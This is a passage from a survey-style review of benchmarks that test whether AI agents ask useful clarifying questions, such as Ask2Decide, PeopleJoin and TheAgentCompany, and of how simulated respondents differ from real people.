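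An experiment with the game *Battleship* shows that asking more informative questions can barely improve a model's play. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), one player asked yes-or-no questions about a hidden board and fired at it, while a partner who could see the board answered. When a program picked the most informative of several questions that a model had proposed, the information gained per question rose by up to 0.227 bits, but the accuracy scores of GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that scored only the questions would have shown a large improvement even though play barely improved. Grand and colleagues suggest that these models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76.

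### Where the probabilities come from

In the parcel example, the chance of a deadline came from past requests. An agent rarely has such a record, so it usually has to estimate the chance. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by how useful the expected answer would be, using about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums. Dong and colleagues ask a language model for the probabilities directly, then have it simulate the possible answers and update its estimates after each one.

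They tested the method with a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's stated confidence was high enough, and tuned those rules for each setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01 and the best tuned rule scored 3.65. At 0.20 points per question, the method scored −0.96, below the zero that an agent got by never asking.

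An agent that has correct beliefs and asks only when a question is worth its cost can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The loss at 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help, though the loss could also be due to chance. Overestimation would fit the researchers' finding that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases, which carried most of the points, than for animals.

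A test designer who wants to label questions as good or bad has the same problem. Asking about a deadline is worth €24 if the designer sets the chance of one at 20%, but €1.70 if the designer sets it at 1%, and neither probability is obviously right for an invented parcel.

### Replacing probabilities with the worst case

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, assigning nurses and blending candy. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. An *operator*, a simulated respondent calibrated on sessions with people, holds facts about today that the records lack, such as a truck breakdown this morning or a carer's lapsed certificate. The researchers use a *solver*, a program that finds the best plan under a given set of rules, to calculate how much each fact matters.

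They first need a score for a plan. Let θ be a planning problem, f(x; θ) the cost of plan x in that problem, and z(θ) the cost of the best possible plan. The *loss* of x is

- ℓ(x; θ) = 1 if the plan cannot be carried out, and otherwise
- ℓ(x; θ) = (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|, up to a maximum of 1.

A loss of 0 means that the plan is as good as any, and 0.1 means that it costs 10% more than necessary.

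Now suppose that the agent knows a set S of the hidden facts and lacks the fact h. It could be facing either of two problems, θ_S, where h doesn't hold, or θ_S∪{h}, where it does, and it has to choose one plan for both. The *regret* of h is the loss of the safest choice:

Δ_h(S) = min over x of max { ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_S∪{h}) }

The solver finds each plan's loss in the worse of the two problems and picks the plan with the smallest such loss. This is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951. If one plan is best in both problems, the regret is 0 and the agent has nothing to gain by asking.

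In the parcel example, the fast route is the best choice if there is a deadline and costs 30% more than necessary if there isn't, so its worst loss is 0.30. The cheap route is best without a deadline, but with one it costs €170 more than the fast route's €130, which gives it the maximum loss of 1. The fast route is therefore the safer choice, and the regret from not knowing whether there is a deadline is 0.30.

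This calculation uses no probabilities, so the regret is 0.30 whether one parcel in five has a deadline or one in a thousand. A dispatcher wouldn't want an agent to ask about deadlines if only one parcel in a thousand had one. *UCP-Networks* (2013), a paper on how a program can find out what its user prefers, defends minimax regret as reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities, but questions whether an improvement in the worst case is the right thing to weigh against the burden of asking a question. Ignoring probabilities does less harm when labeling a test than when running an agent, because every hidden fact in the test is true. But it means an agent gets no credit for knowing which omissions are common.

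Other researchers had already used regret to choose questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that questions its user until the regret is acceptably low or more questions would be too burdensome. In Ask2Decide, the regret is only a label that the agent never sees.

### Facts that cost money but change nothing

Comparing the best plan's cost with and without a fact measures how much the fact matters when it only rules out plans, as a closed road does. This shortcut can fail when the fact changes prices, as the candy task shows.

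With every true price, the best blend earns $2,800. If the agent had an outdated price for glucose syrup, the best blend would appear to earn $3,250, and with an outdated maltose price, $5,110. The true glucose price doesn't change which blend is best, so an agent that never asks for it earns less than it expected but still picks the right blend, and its regret is 0. The true maltose price does change the best blend, and an agent that doesn't ask for it has a regret of 0.093. Even then, no blend could have avoided most of the drop from the expected $5,110.

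### Facts that matter only in combination

The regret of a fact depends on what else the agent knows, so Tang and colleagues calculate it twice, once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that knows every other hidden fact. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles. These are three of the hidden facts:

| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with every other fact known |
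|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| Rides may last no more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 1's return time looks very important to an agent that has only the records. Once the agent knows the other facts, the return time hardly matters, probably because those facts already force a plan that brings the vehicle back early. The ride limit makes no difference by itself but makes a large difference in combination with the other facts.

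A simpler case shows how a fact can be useless on its own. Suppose a van can cross a river by either of two bridges for €100, or take a detour for €130. The records show both bridges open, but both are closed. Learning about just one closure changes nothing, because the agent still expects the van to be able to use the other bridge. Each closure has a regret of 0 by itself and 0.30 once the agent knows about the other. An agent that compared each possible closure with the records, one at a time, would see no reason to ask about either and could send the van to a closed bridge.

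*UCP-Networks* describes the same weakness in its own procedure, which picks one question at a time and so can miss a series of questions that would reduce regret only if all of them were asked. Dong and colleagues' method also looks just one question ahead. Calculating the value of every possible series would solve this in principle, but the number of series grows too fast for that to be practical.

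### Twins

An agent can uncover many useful facts by asking about everything. To detect indiscriminate asking, Ask2Decide includes *twins*, which have the same form as a useful fact but concern a different object and don't change the best plan. For example, the return time for vehicle 2 is a twin of the return time for vehicle 1. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 131 change the best plan when the agent knows all the others, and 95 are twins. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn a larger share of the useful facts than of the twins, while one that asks indiscriminately should learn equal shares of both.

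Asking about a twin isn't always a mistake. The solver has vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline from the start, so it can show that the deadline changes nothing. The agent has to ask for the deadline, and one of 9:30 might have ruined its plan. By Howard's measure, which averages over the possible answers, the question could have been well worth asking. Even a perfect agent would therefore ask about some twins, so the right comparison is with the number a perfect agent would ask about, which nobody has measured yet. Tang and colleagues suggest building an agent that uses the solver to rank its questions by regret, which would be a useful reference point.

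The solver found a twin irrelevant in the two situations it checked, where the agent knows none of the other hidden facts or all of them. The twin could still matter to an agent that knows only some of them.

### Why the first plan counts

The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" The agent can exchange up to 15 messages with the operator and submit a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it. The main score is the loss of the first plan. After a rejection, the agent knows that the plan is wrong and often which part is at fault, so later plans also measure how well it learns from its mistakes.

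Each agent also does every task with all the facts supplied. The *asking gap* is the loss of the first plan when the facts are withheld minus the loss when they are supplied.

Tang and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks:

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss with facts supplied | Asking gap | Loss of last plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
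| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Most of the loss came from plans that could not be carried out, which made up 58% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans and 98% of GLM-5.3 Flash's. With the facts supplied, the share was between 5% and 28%.

Scoring only the final plan would be misleading, because in a real depot a rejected plan may already have sent a van to the wrong place. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had almost the same loss on the last plan (last column), although their losses on the first plan were quite different. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections.

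The asking gap can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest gap of the four, slightly smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only because it did much worse with the facts supplied. Since no loss can exceed 1, a model that already does badly with the facts supplied has less room to get worse.

### A weak preference for useful facts

Here is the share of useful facts and of twins that each agent had learned before its first plan. The last two columns cover 17 large tasks, which involve many named flights, ships, trips or clients:

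| Model | Useful facts, all tasks | Twins, all tasks | Useful facts, large tasks | Twins, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |

GLM-5.3 Flash learned 3% of the useful facts and none of the twins. The other three models learned a larger share of the useful facts than of the twins, by 5 to 11 percentage points. The operator sometimes volunteers a fact, but the gap is similar, 5 to 12 points, when counting only facts the agent asked about. The uncertainty ranges for useful facts and twins overlap for every model, so the true gaps may be smaller.

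It disappeared on the large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, against 3.3 on the easiest tasks, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.88. When it was given the facts, its loss was 0.07, so it could solve these problems well. Missing even one fact often makes a plan impossible to carry out, and the large tasks have between two and five useful facts each. An agent with a 37% chance of learning each of three facts would know all three about 5% of the time.

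This shows that an agent with 15 messages and a long list of flights can't rely on persistence alone. It doesn't prove that extra questions are useless, because nobody varied the number of questions while keeping the task the same. The large tasks have more objects to ask about, and the operator refuses to answer a question that covers more than three. The agent could use the solver to narrow the list of flights. If a plan has a vehicle returning at 11:30 and would fail if the vehicle had to return earlier, the agent should ask about that vehicle first.

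DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on the large tasks even when it was given every fact, so better questions alone would not have been enough.

### How much weight the results can bear

Each model did each task only once in each condition, so a difference of a few points between two models, such as the asking gaps of 0.57 and 0.56, is not meaningful. But the difference between having the facts and having to ask for them is far too large to be due to chance. Three of the four models are "Flash" versions, which developers build to be fast and cheap, and their larger counterparts might ask better questions.

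Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work, so the tasks and numbers may change. For the two largest tasks, the solver couldn't prove which plan was best, and the regret labels are ranges. The loss treats a plan that costs twice as much as necessary the same as one that breaks the rules. This simplifies scoring but wouldn't suit every company.

A bigger limitation is that the tasks are narrow. Every Ask2Decide task has a plan that a program can check and a cost it can calculate, but few office tasks have either.

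### Tasks without a solver

Alternatively, people can judge how much each fact matters. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, do this in OR-Clarify. It also uses planning problems, but tests only whether the agent recovers the missing requirements and doesn't ask for a plan. Each of the 178 hidden requirements has a grade from P0, the most important, to P2. P0 covers requirements that change the problem itself, such as whether a courier must return to the start. P1 covers substantial ones, such as whether there is a penalty for unmet demand, and P2 covers minor ones, such as whether a vehicle's schedule may run past midnight.

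An agent succeeds if its questions cover every P0 and P1 requirement in a case. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, did this in 58.3% of runs. In one experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a reviewing model judged that the agent stopped asking too early in 203 of 500 runs.

More questions did help in part of this study. When the agent had to offer multiple-choice answers, a method that kept a list of open gaps raised the success rate from 50.6% to 67.5% and the number of questions from about 2 to 10. But with free-form questions, the agent asked 4.8 questions and succeeded in 53.8% of runs using the full method, compared with 9.5 questions and 50.6% using a simplified version.

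Grades like these are quick to assign and need no solver, but nearly 90% of the requirements are P0 or P1, so the grades hardly separate important facts from others. They also describe the type of requirement, not its effect on the plan. The 25-minute ride limit would probably count as substantial, although by itself it doesn't change the plan.

Another approach is to measure a fact's value by running agents with and without it. The trials that Pu and colleagues used to sort their damaged tasks come close to this. When they removed a rule or threshold from software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@3 of 36.7%, which rose by 40.8 points when it could ask. When they removed background context, it passed 91.7% and gained nothing from asking, though this result apparently comes from only a dozen tasks.

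The results of such trials depend on the agent as well as the fact, so a fact will appear to have no value if the model is too weak to use it. The trials also need many runs, whereas a solver can compute the exact answer once. To find the regret-like value of four facts, both alone and in combination, a tester would need ten versions of the task: one with no facts, one with all four, four with a single fact, and four with a single fact missing. Even with 100 runs of each version, the difference between two pass rates near 50% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

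A language model can also estimate how good a result would be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that has a model propose several things the user might want, simulate the user's answer to each candidate question, and score the resulting action against each possibility. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

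On ADAPT, a test in which an agent prepares meals for a person with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximized information gain instead of value was about as accurate but asked more. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less, because acting first had become an easy way to find out what they wanted.

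This is good evidence that an agent can use rough estimates of value to choose its questions, but weaker evidence that a benchmark could use them as labels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a similar automatic score for answer quality agreed with human judgments in 41 of 57 cases. An error rate of more than a quarter would hide a regret of 0.093, though not a regret of 1.

Many tasks lack a loss function, and no model can supply one reliably. In the renewal example, if nobody had promised the client a discount, offering €44 instead of €50 would cost the company €1,200 a month on 200 licences. If somebody had promised one, the company might lose the client by offering €50, or it might only have to apologise. Which mistake is worse depends on the client, and someone at the company would have to decide that before anyone could calculate the regret.

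Comparing twin versions of a task doesn't require a loss function. A test designer can create a twin of the renewal task by adding a second phone promise, for a discount on a product the client isn't renewing, and checking that the correct offer is still €44. The agent needs only one question, asking the account manager what was promised on these licences. If it asks about every product the client has ever bought, it will also find the discount, and the record of the episode will show the questions that led to it.

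## Finding the right person and simulating the answer

An analyst who suspects that an account manager promised a discount still has to find out which one. Employees often know this, but a newly installed agent has only the staff directory, whose entries may be vague or out of date.

A test that includes people also needs someone to answer the agent's messages, for every agent and every repeated run. Paying people to do this is expensive, so most designers use a simulated respondent. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how that respondent behaves.

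### Knowledge spread across colleagues

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can work out whom to ask. Each task takes place in an invented organization of up to 20 employees, who hold different documents. One employee gives the agent a request. The agent can search that employee's documents, look up colleagues in a directory, and message them one at a time. It then combines what it learns into an answer. GPT-4 Turbo plays every colleague, using that colleague's description and documents.

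PeopleJoin has two domains. The first, PeopleJoin-QA, has 500 questions about tables of data, taken from a collection of databases with known answers. The researchers gave each table to a different employee and then made some of the information harder to collect:

- *Split*: two employees each hold half of a table's rows. This affects 25% of the questions.
- *Redirection*: the directory points to an employee who doesn't have the table but knows who does. This affects 22%.
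- *Missing*: nobody has the table, and the agent should report that it can't answer. This affects 9%.

All three could happen in the renewal task. Two account managers might each know about some of the client's discounts, the directory might name Chen when Dante now handles the client, or the person who made the promise might have left the company.

The directory entries are deliberately vague, such as "Chen might know about student demographics". But a search returns up to ten people and no organization has more than 20, so an agent can see most of the staff in one or two searches. Finding the right person among the 7,500 employees of the biotechnology company that Lykke and colleagues studied would be much harder.

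In the second domain, PeopleJoin-DocCreation, the agent writes 200 summaries of news topics. Each summary is based on an average of 2.7 articles, which are spread among the employees. The directory lists keywords for the topics each person knows about.

A language model grades each answer in PeopleJoin-QA as 0, 50 or 100 by comparing it with the known answer. Summaries get separate scores for overlap with a reference summary and for relevance, consistency and coherence. Jhamtani and colleagues also count the messages, the words exchanged and the people contacted. Because they know who holds each document, they can calculate what share of the people contacted were needed (precision) and what share of the people needed were contacted (recall).

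These are the results for PeopleJoin-QA, with a perfect agent for comparison:

| Agent | Answer score | Messages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.8 | 9.0 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 9.7 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 24.4 | 6.7 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to message everyone once | 34.6 | 11.4 | 0.37 | not reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo, messaging no colleagues | 19.2 | 4.1 | none | none |
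| Perfect agent | 100 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sending the user's question to everyone worked much worse than choosing whom to ask. Each colleague usually held only part of the answer, and the agent that messaged everyone was told to do so only once, so it couldn't follow up.

Even with a recall of 0.89, missing one person can ruin an answer. Jhamtani and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4 Turbo's imperfect attempts. In half of them, the agent had failed to contact everyone it needed, and it then either gave a wrong answer or told the user that it couldn't get all the information. In another quarter, it worded a question so badly or narrowly that a colleague who had the information concluded that they didn't have it. An account manager who promised a client 12% in April could truthfully answer no to "Did you promise this client 10% in March?"

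Redirection was the hardest complication, with an average score of 38.0, compared with 50.0 for split tables and 87.5 for questions that nobody could answer. An agent that gives up easily does well on unanswerable questions, so the 87.5 is less impressive than it looks.

In PeopleJoin-DocCreation, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo struggled mainly after it had found the right people. It rarely contacted anyone it didn't need (precision 0.99), probably because the directory's keywords made the right people easy to spot. Of 40 weak attempts, 38% failed because the agent didn't ask a follow-up question when one colleague had several relevant articles. In another 38%, a colleague's comment distracted the agent, and it ended the conversation early or lost track of its goal.

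These models are now old, and current agents would probably score much higher. The comparisons also include no run with every table available to the agent from the start, so some of the failures may come from the agent misreading the tables. They do include an agent that used only the user's own documents, which shows how much it could score without asking anyone.

### Coworkers as one source among many

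Asking colleagues is the whole task in PeopleJoin, while *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes it part of longer work. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company with its own code host, file store, project tracker and chat program. In 41 of them, the agent talks to simulated coworkers through the chat program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays each coworker from a profile that gives a name, role, responsibilities and projects.

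In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form that claims a credit for research spending. Most of the figures are in company files, but two questions are ambiguous, and only the finance director, David Wong, can settle them. The agent earns five points if all 16 answers are right and three for asking Wong. The score for partial credit is

½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ if the agent earned every point

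An agent that guessed both ambiguous answers correctly without writing to Wong would earn five of the eight points, for a score of 31%, and the task would count as incomplete. The task therefore measures whether the agent asked as well as whether it was right, but not whether it can work out whom to ask, because the instructions name Wong.

In a September 2025 revision of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, completing 30.3% of tasks, or 39.3% with partial credit. It took about 27 steps and cost $4.20 per task. That result is now out of date, and the newer models that Pu and colleagues ran on a selection of these tasks had an average pass@3 of 66% when nothing was missing, although that measure allows three attempts.

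Two of the failures Xu and colleagues describe involve finding or contacting the right person. In one, the agent asked a coworker named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex told it to meet Chen Xinyi, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. In the other, the agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name.

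The first example also shows a mistake by the respondent. Alex described Chen Xinyi as a member of the frontend team, but the company's staff list gives her job as human resources manager. Xu and colleagues examined the 41 tasks that involve coworkers and found only one run with a problem caused by the simulation, so they consider such errors rare. The mistake did no harm here, but it could have sent an agent that needed a frontend engineer to the wrong person.

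### A stored answer or a language model

The simplest respondent is a lookup such as HiL-Bench's asking tool, which returns either a stored answer or a refusal. Every agent that asks the same thing should get the same reply, and the tool can't reveal a fact that nobody asked about. But it also can't ask the agent to clarify a question, refer the agent to someone else, or give a partial answer.

A language model can do all of these things. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, made language-model respondents popular. In its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, for example to return one item and exchange another. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the orders, and follow the company's policies. A run succeeds if the final state of the database matches the one correct state and the agent's replies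 contain any information the instructions require.

When a language model plays the customer, the score depends on that model as well as on the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same agent's scores therefore differed by almost nine points, a gap that would look like real progress if it separated two agents on a leaderboard.

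A model can also add facts of its own, as PersonaCUABench's simulated users did when they replied with constraints that the scoring didn't include.

### How simulated users differ from people

Designers used simulated users for some time before checking them against people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) still described direct comparisons as scarce, but three larger ones now exist.

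In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from AI assistants with a maths problem or a document, and had GPT-4o simulate the same users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

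| Study | What it measured | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Words per message, maths tutoring | 15.5 | 87.6 |
| Dou and colleagues | Words per message, writing documents | 32.6 | 77.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Polite messages | 19.9% | 39.2% |
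| Seshadri and colleagues | Messages with a question | 9.8% | 18.8% |

All three studies found that simulated users were more polite than people. They agree less about message length. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators used similar numbers of words per message. This could be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' result, because people who mix very short messages with long ones can have the same average as a simulator that writes only medium-length ones.

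For tests of missing information, the most important difference is how much a simulator volunteers. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators tend to pack names, e-mail addresses and order numbers into their early messages, while a real customer might only ask for help with a return. The agent then has less to ask about. A helpful simulator also hides the difference between good and bad questions. Suppose one agent asks the account manager what discount the client was promised, and another asks whether there is anything it should know. The simulator might mention the 12% discount to both, but a busy person might answer the second agent with "don't think so".

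Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that exaggerates what agents can do.

Part of that gap may come from the role-play. Real customers know what they want, but participants following written instructions can forget a request or accept the wrong item, and τ-bench then records a failure. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Real customers also make mistakes, so a test shouldn't remove every mistake, but 14 points is probably too high an estimate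 of how much harder real customers are to serve.

Simulated users don't always make an agent look better than it does with real people. Seshadri and colleagues grouped their tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user in five runs. With American participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Some of the first difference comes from the grouping, because the agent was probably also unlucky on tasks it failed five times in a row and would do better on them in any new set of runs. Bad luck can't explain the second difference as easily, although each group had only three tasks.

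A simulator also represents some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results matched the second group's less closely, so a benchmark that relied on the simulator would have hidden much of this gap.

### Making a simulator more like a person

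Stronger models don't reliably imitate people better. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or simulate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Telling a simulator how people behave can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people.

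Dou and colleagues got better results with individual profiles. They used a model to extract details from each person's conversation, such as how long the messages were, how the person gave feedback and what they already understood, and gave these to the simulator. With these profiles, the rank correlation between ratings of the assistants from simulated conversations and people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5 to $7 for one with a person.

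The profiles come from conversations with real people, which someone has to collect first. A designer can then reuse the profiles, as Dou and colleagues did to compare 18 assistants. But ratings are a broad measure, so a simulator could reproduce people's ratings of an assistant and still reveal facts more readily than people do.

### An operator calibrated on people

Tang and colleagues observed how people reveal facts. In 79 sessions on 22 of Ask2Decide's planning tasks, 19 participants played the operator, who knows the facts missing from the agent's records. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent. Each participant saw the hidden facts and a check of whether the agent's plan would work, and could consult an assistant that pointed to the fact a question was about. These aids were meant to put participants in the position of an expert who knows the day's facts by heart. Participants answered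 in their own words and accepted or rejected the agent's plans.

Half of their 321 replies had no more than 15 characters, not counting spaces, and 41% had no punctuation. The participants differed most from an ordinary simulator when they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of those replies, they rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model with the same facts and rules, but no calibration, withheld that fact only 7% of the time. In the renewal task, a reply that withholds the fact would be "that price is wrong". A reply that states it would be "that price is wrong, we promised them 12%", which gives the agent the missing fact without the agent having to ask.

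The researchers then built a calibrated operator, CalOp, which produces a reply in three steps:

1. A program chooses the type of reply at random, using the rates observed in people. It decides, for example, whether to reject a plan with or without the correcting fact, how many facts to reveal at most, and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model picks the facts that the agent's message asks about.
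3. The model writes the reply at the chosen length, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

Here is how the operators compared on the 22 tasks:

| | People | Uncalibrated operator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply, without spaces or punctuation | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Correcting fact withheld after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
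| Final plan optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Final plan could be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Loss of final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

CalOp's replies are much closer to people's, but the agent's final plans were about equally good with all three, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Withholding a fact may matter little when the agent can still ask for it and revise its plan twice.

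The agent's first plans differed more: 32.9% could not be carried out when it worked with people, against 48.5% with the uncalibrated operator. So the uncalibrated operator didn't make the task easier here, at least before the first plan. People revealed slightly more facts per reply, which might explain some of the difference.

Tang and colleagues don't report first plans for CalOp in this comparison, although the loss of the first plan is the benchmark's main score. In a later run on 24 tasks, 16 of the first plans made with CalOp could not be carried out, compared with 14 with the uncalibrated operator. Both rates are far above the 32.9% with people, but the later run used a different solver and extra checks on the operator's replies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The first plans' average loss was 0.68 with CalOp and 0.59 without calibration. More of the final plans were optimal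 with CalOp (20 against 17), but their average loss was slightly higher (0.17 against 0.14) because one more plan could not be carried out. With one run per task, none of these differences is reliable.

The benchmark's main finding holds with either operator. When the agent received every hidden fact in the first message, only one or two of its 24 first plans failed.

CalOp's replies probably match people's somewhat less closely than the results suggest, because CalOp was the best of several versions that the researchers compared on the same data, and about half the replies in that comparison came from the participants whose habits had set its rates. It also makes mistakes that a lookup would not. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented, and in one task it mentioned a football match without saying that the person couldn't attend, so a scripted agent that asked about every fact still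 missed the best plan.

PeopleJoin included a smaller check of the same kind, on 100 questions, in which a person played one of the colleagues the agent needed to contact. The agent's answer score was 50 with the person and 44 with the full simulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People wrote slightly longer replies than the simulator, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found. The PeopleJoin participants had been told to act as respectful colleagues in a business, which may have made them write more.

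These results suggest choosing the respondent according to what a test should measure. A lookup is enough to test whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks for it. Testing how an agent copes with short, partial or misdirected replies requires a language model that gives such replies about as often as people do in the same kind of task. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and checking that the agents rank in the same order as in the simulation.

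### Respondents who are busy, mistaken or not allowed to answer

Even the calibrated operator is an unusually good colleague, because it replies at once, has the right facts and may share all of them. Jhamtani and colleagues note that PeopleJoin doesn't model slow replies, unreliable replies or busy colleagues. CoworkerBench covers part of this with a clock and delayed replies. Pu and colleagues told an agent that its user was very busy. This changed what the agent believed about the user, but it is a weaker test than making the agent wait.

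Mistaken respondents are harder to handle fairly. An account manager might remember a 10% discount when the promise was 12%. The agent would then send an offer of €45 based on what the right person told it, and a score that looks only at the final price would treat the offer like a guess. A designer could put the correct figure in an old e-mail to test whether the agent checks, but checking isn't always worthwhile.

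In the parcel example from the previous section, asking about a deadline was worth about €18 if the respondent was wrong one time in ten. Asking a second, equally reliable person would add only about €0.90. If the first person reports a deadline, the agent should take the fast route whatever the second says. If the first person reports no deadline, there is less than a 3% chance that one exists. Evaluators should therefore expect an agent to double-check only when a wrong answer would be expensive or the respondent is known to be unreliable.

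A respondent may also know the answer but not be allowed to give it, or may give an answer without the authority to do so. A junior salesperson might tell the agent to offer a 12% discount when only the sales director can approve one. CoworkerBench checks whether agents get approval from the right person, but the respondents in PeopleJoin, τ-bench and Ask2Decide have no such limits on what they can share. The low score on redirection in PeopleJoin suggests that agents of that generation would have struggled with a colleague who refused to answer and sent them to somebody else.

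Simulators that are too cooperative might answer a forbidden question if an agent rephrases it several times. CalOp's design could prevent this because a program selects the reaction before the language model writes anything. The same program could make a respondent refuse, reply an hour late or give a wrong figure, and the model would only supply the words.

The designer would still need to know how often real colleagues do these things. Tang and colleagues could estimate from 321 replies how often people hold back a correction, but their participants had the facts on the screen and nothing else to do. The Microsoft study doesn't provide an error rate either, because the observers didn't check whether what coworkers told the developers was true.

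## Searching the live web for hard-to-find facts

A test doesn't need simulated colleagues if every missing fact is on the public web. The agent gets a question, a search engine and a tool that opens pages, and the tester compares its answer with a stored one. The hard part is writing questions that a single search won't answer. For BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI released in April 2025, question writers started with the answer and then wrote a question for it.

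### Writing a question backwards

InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* describes how human trainers wrote the benchmark's 1,266 questions. For each question, they picked a fact and combined several of its characteristics, each of which also fits many other things. The answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change.

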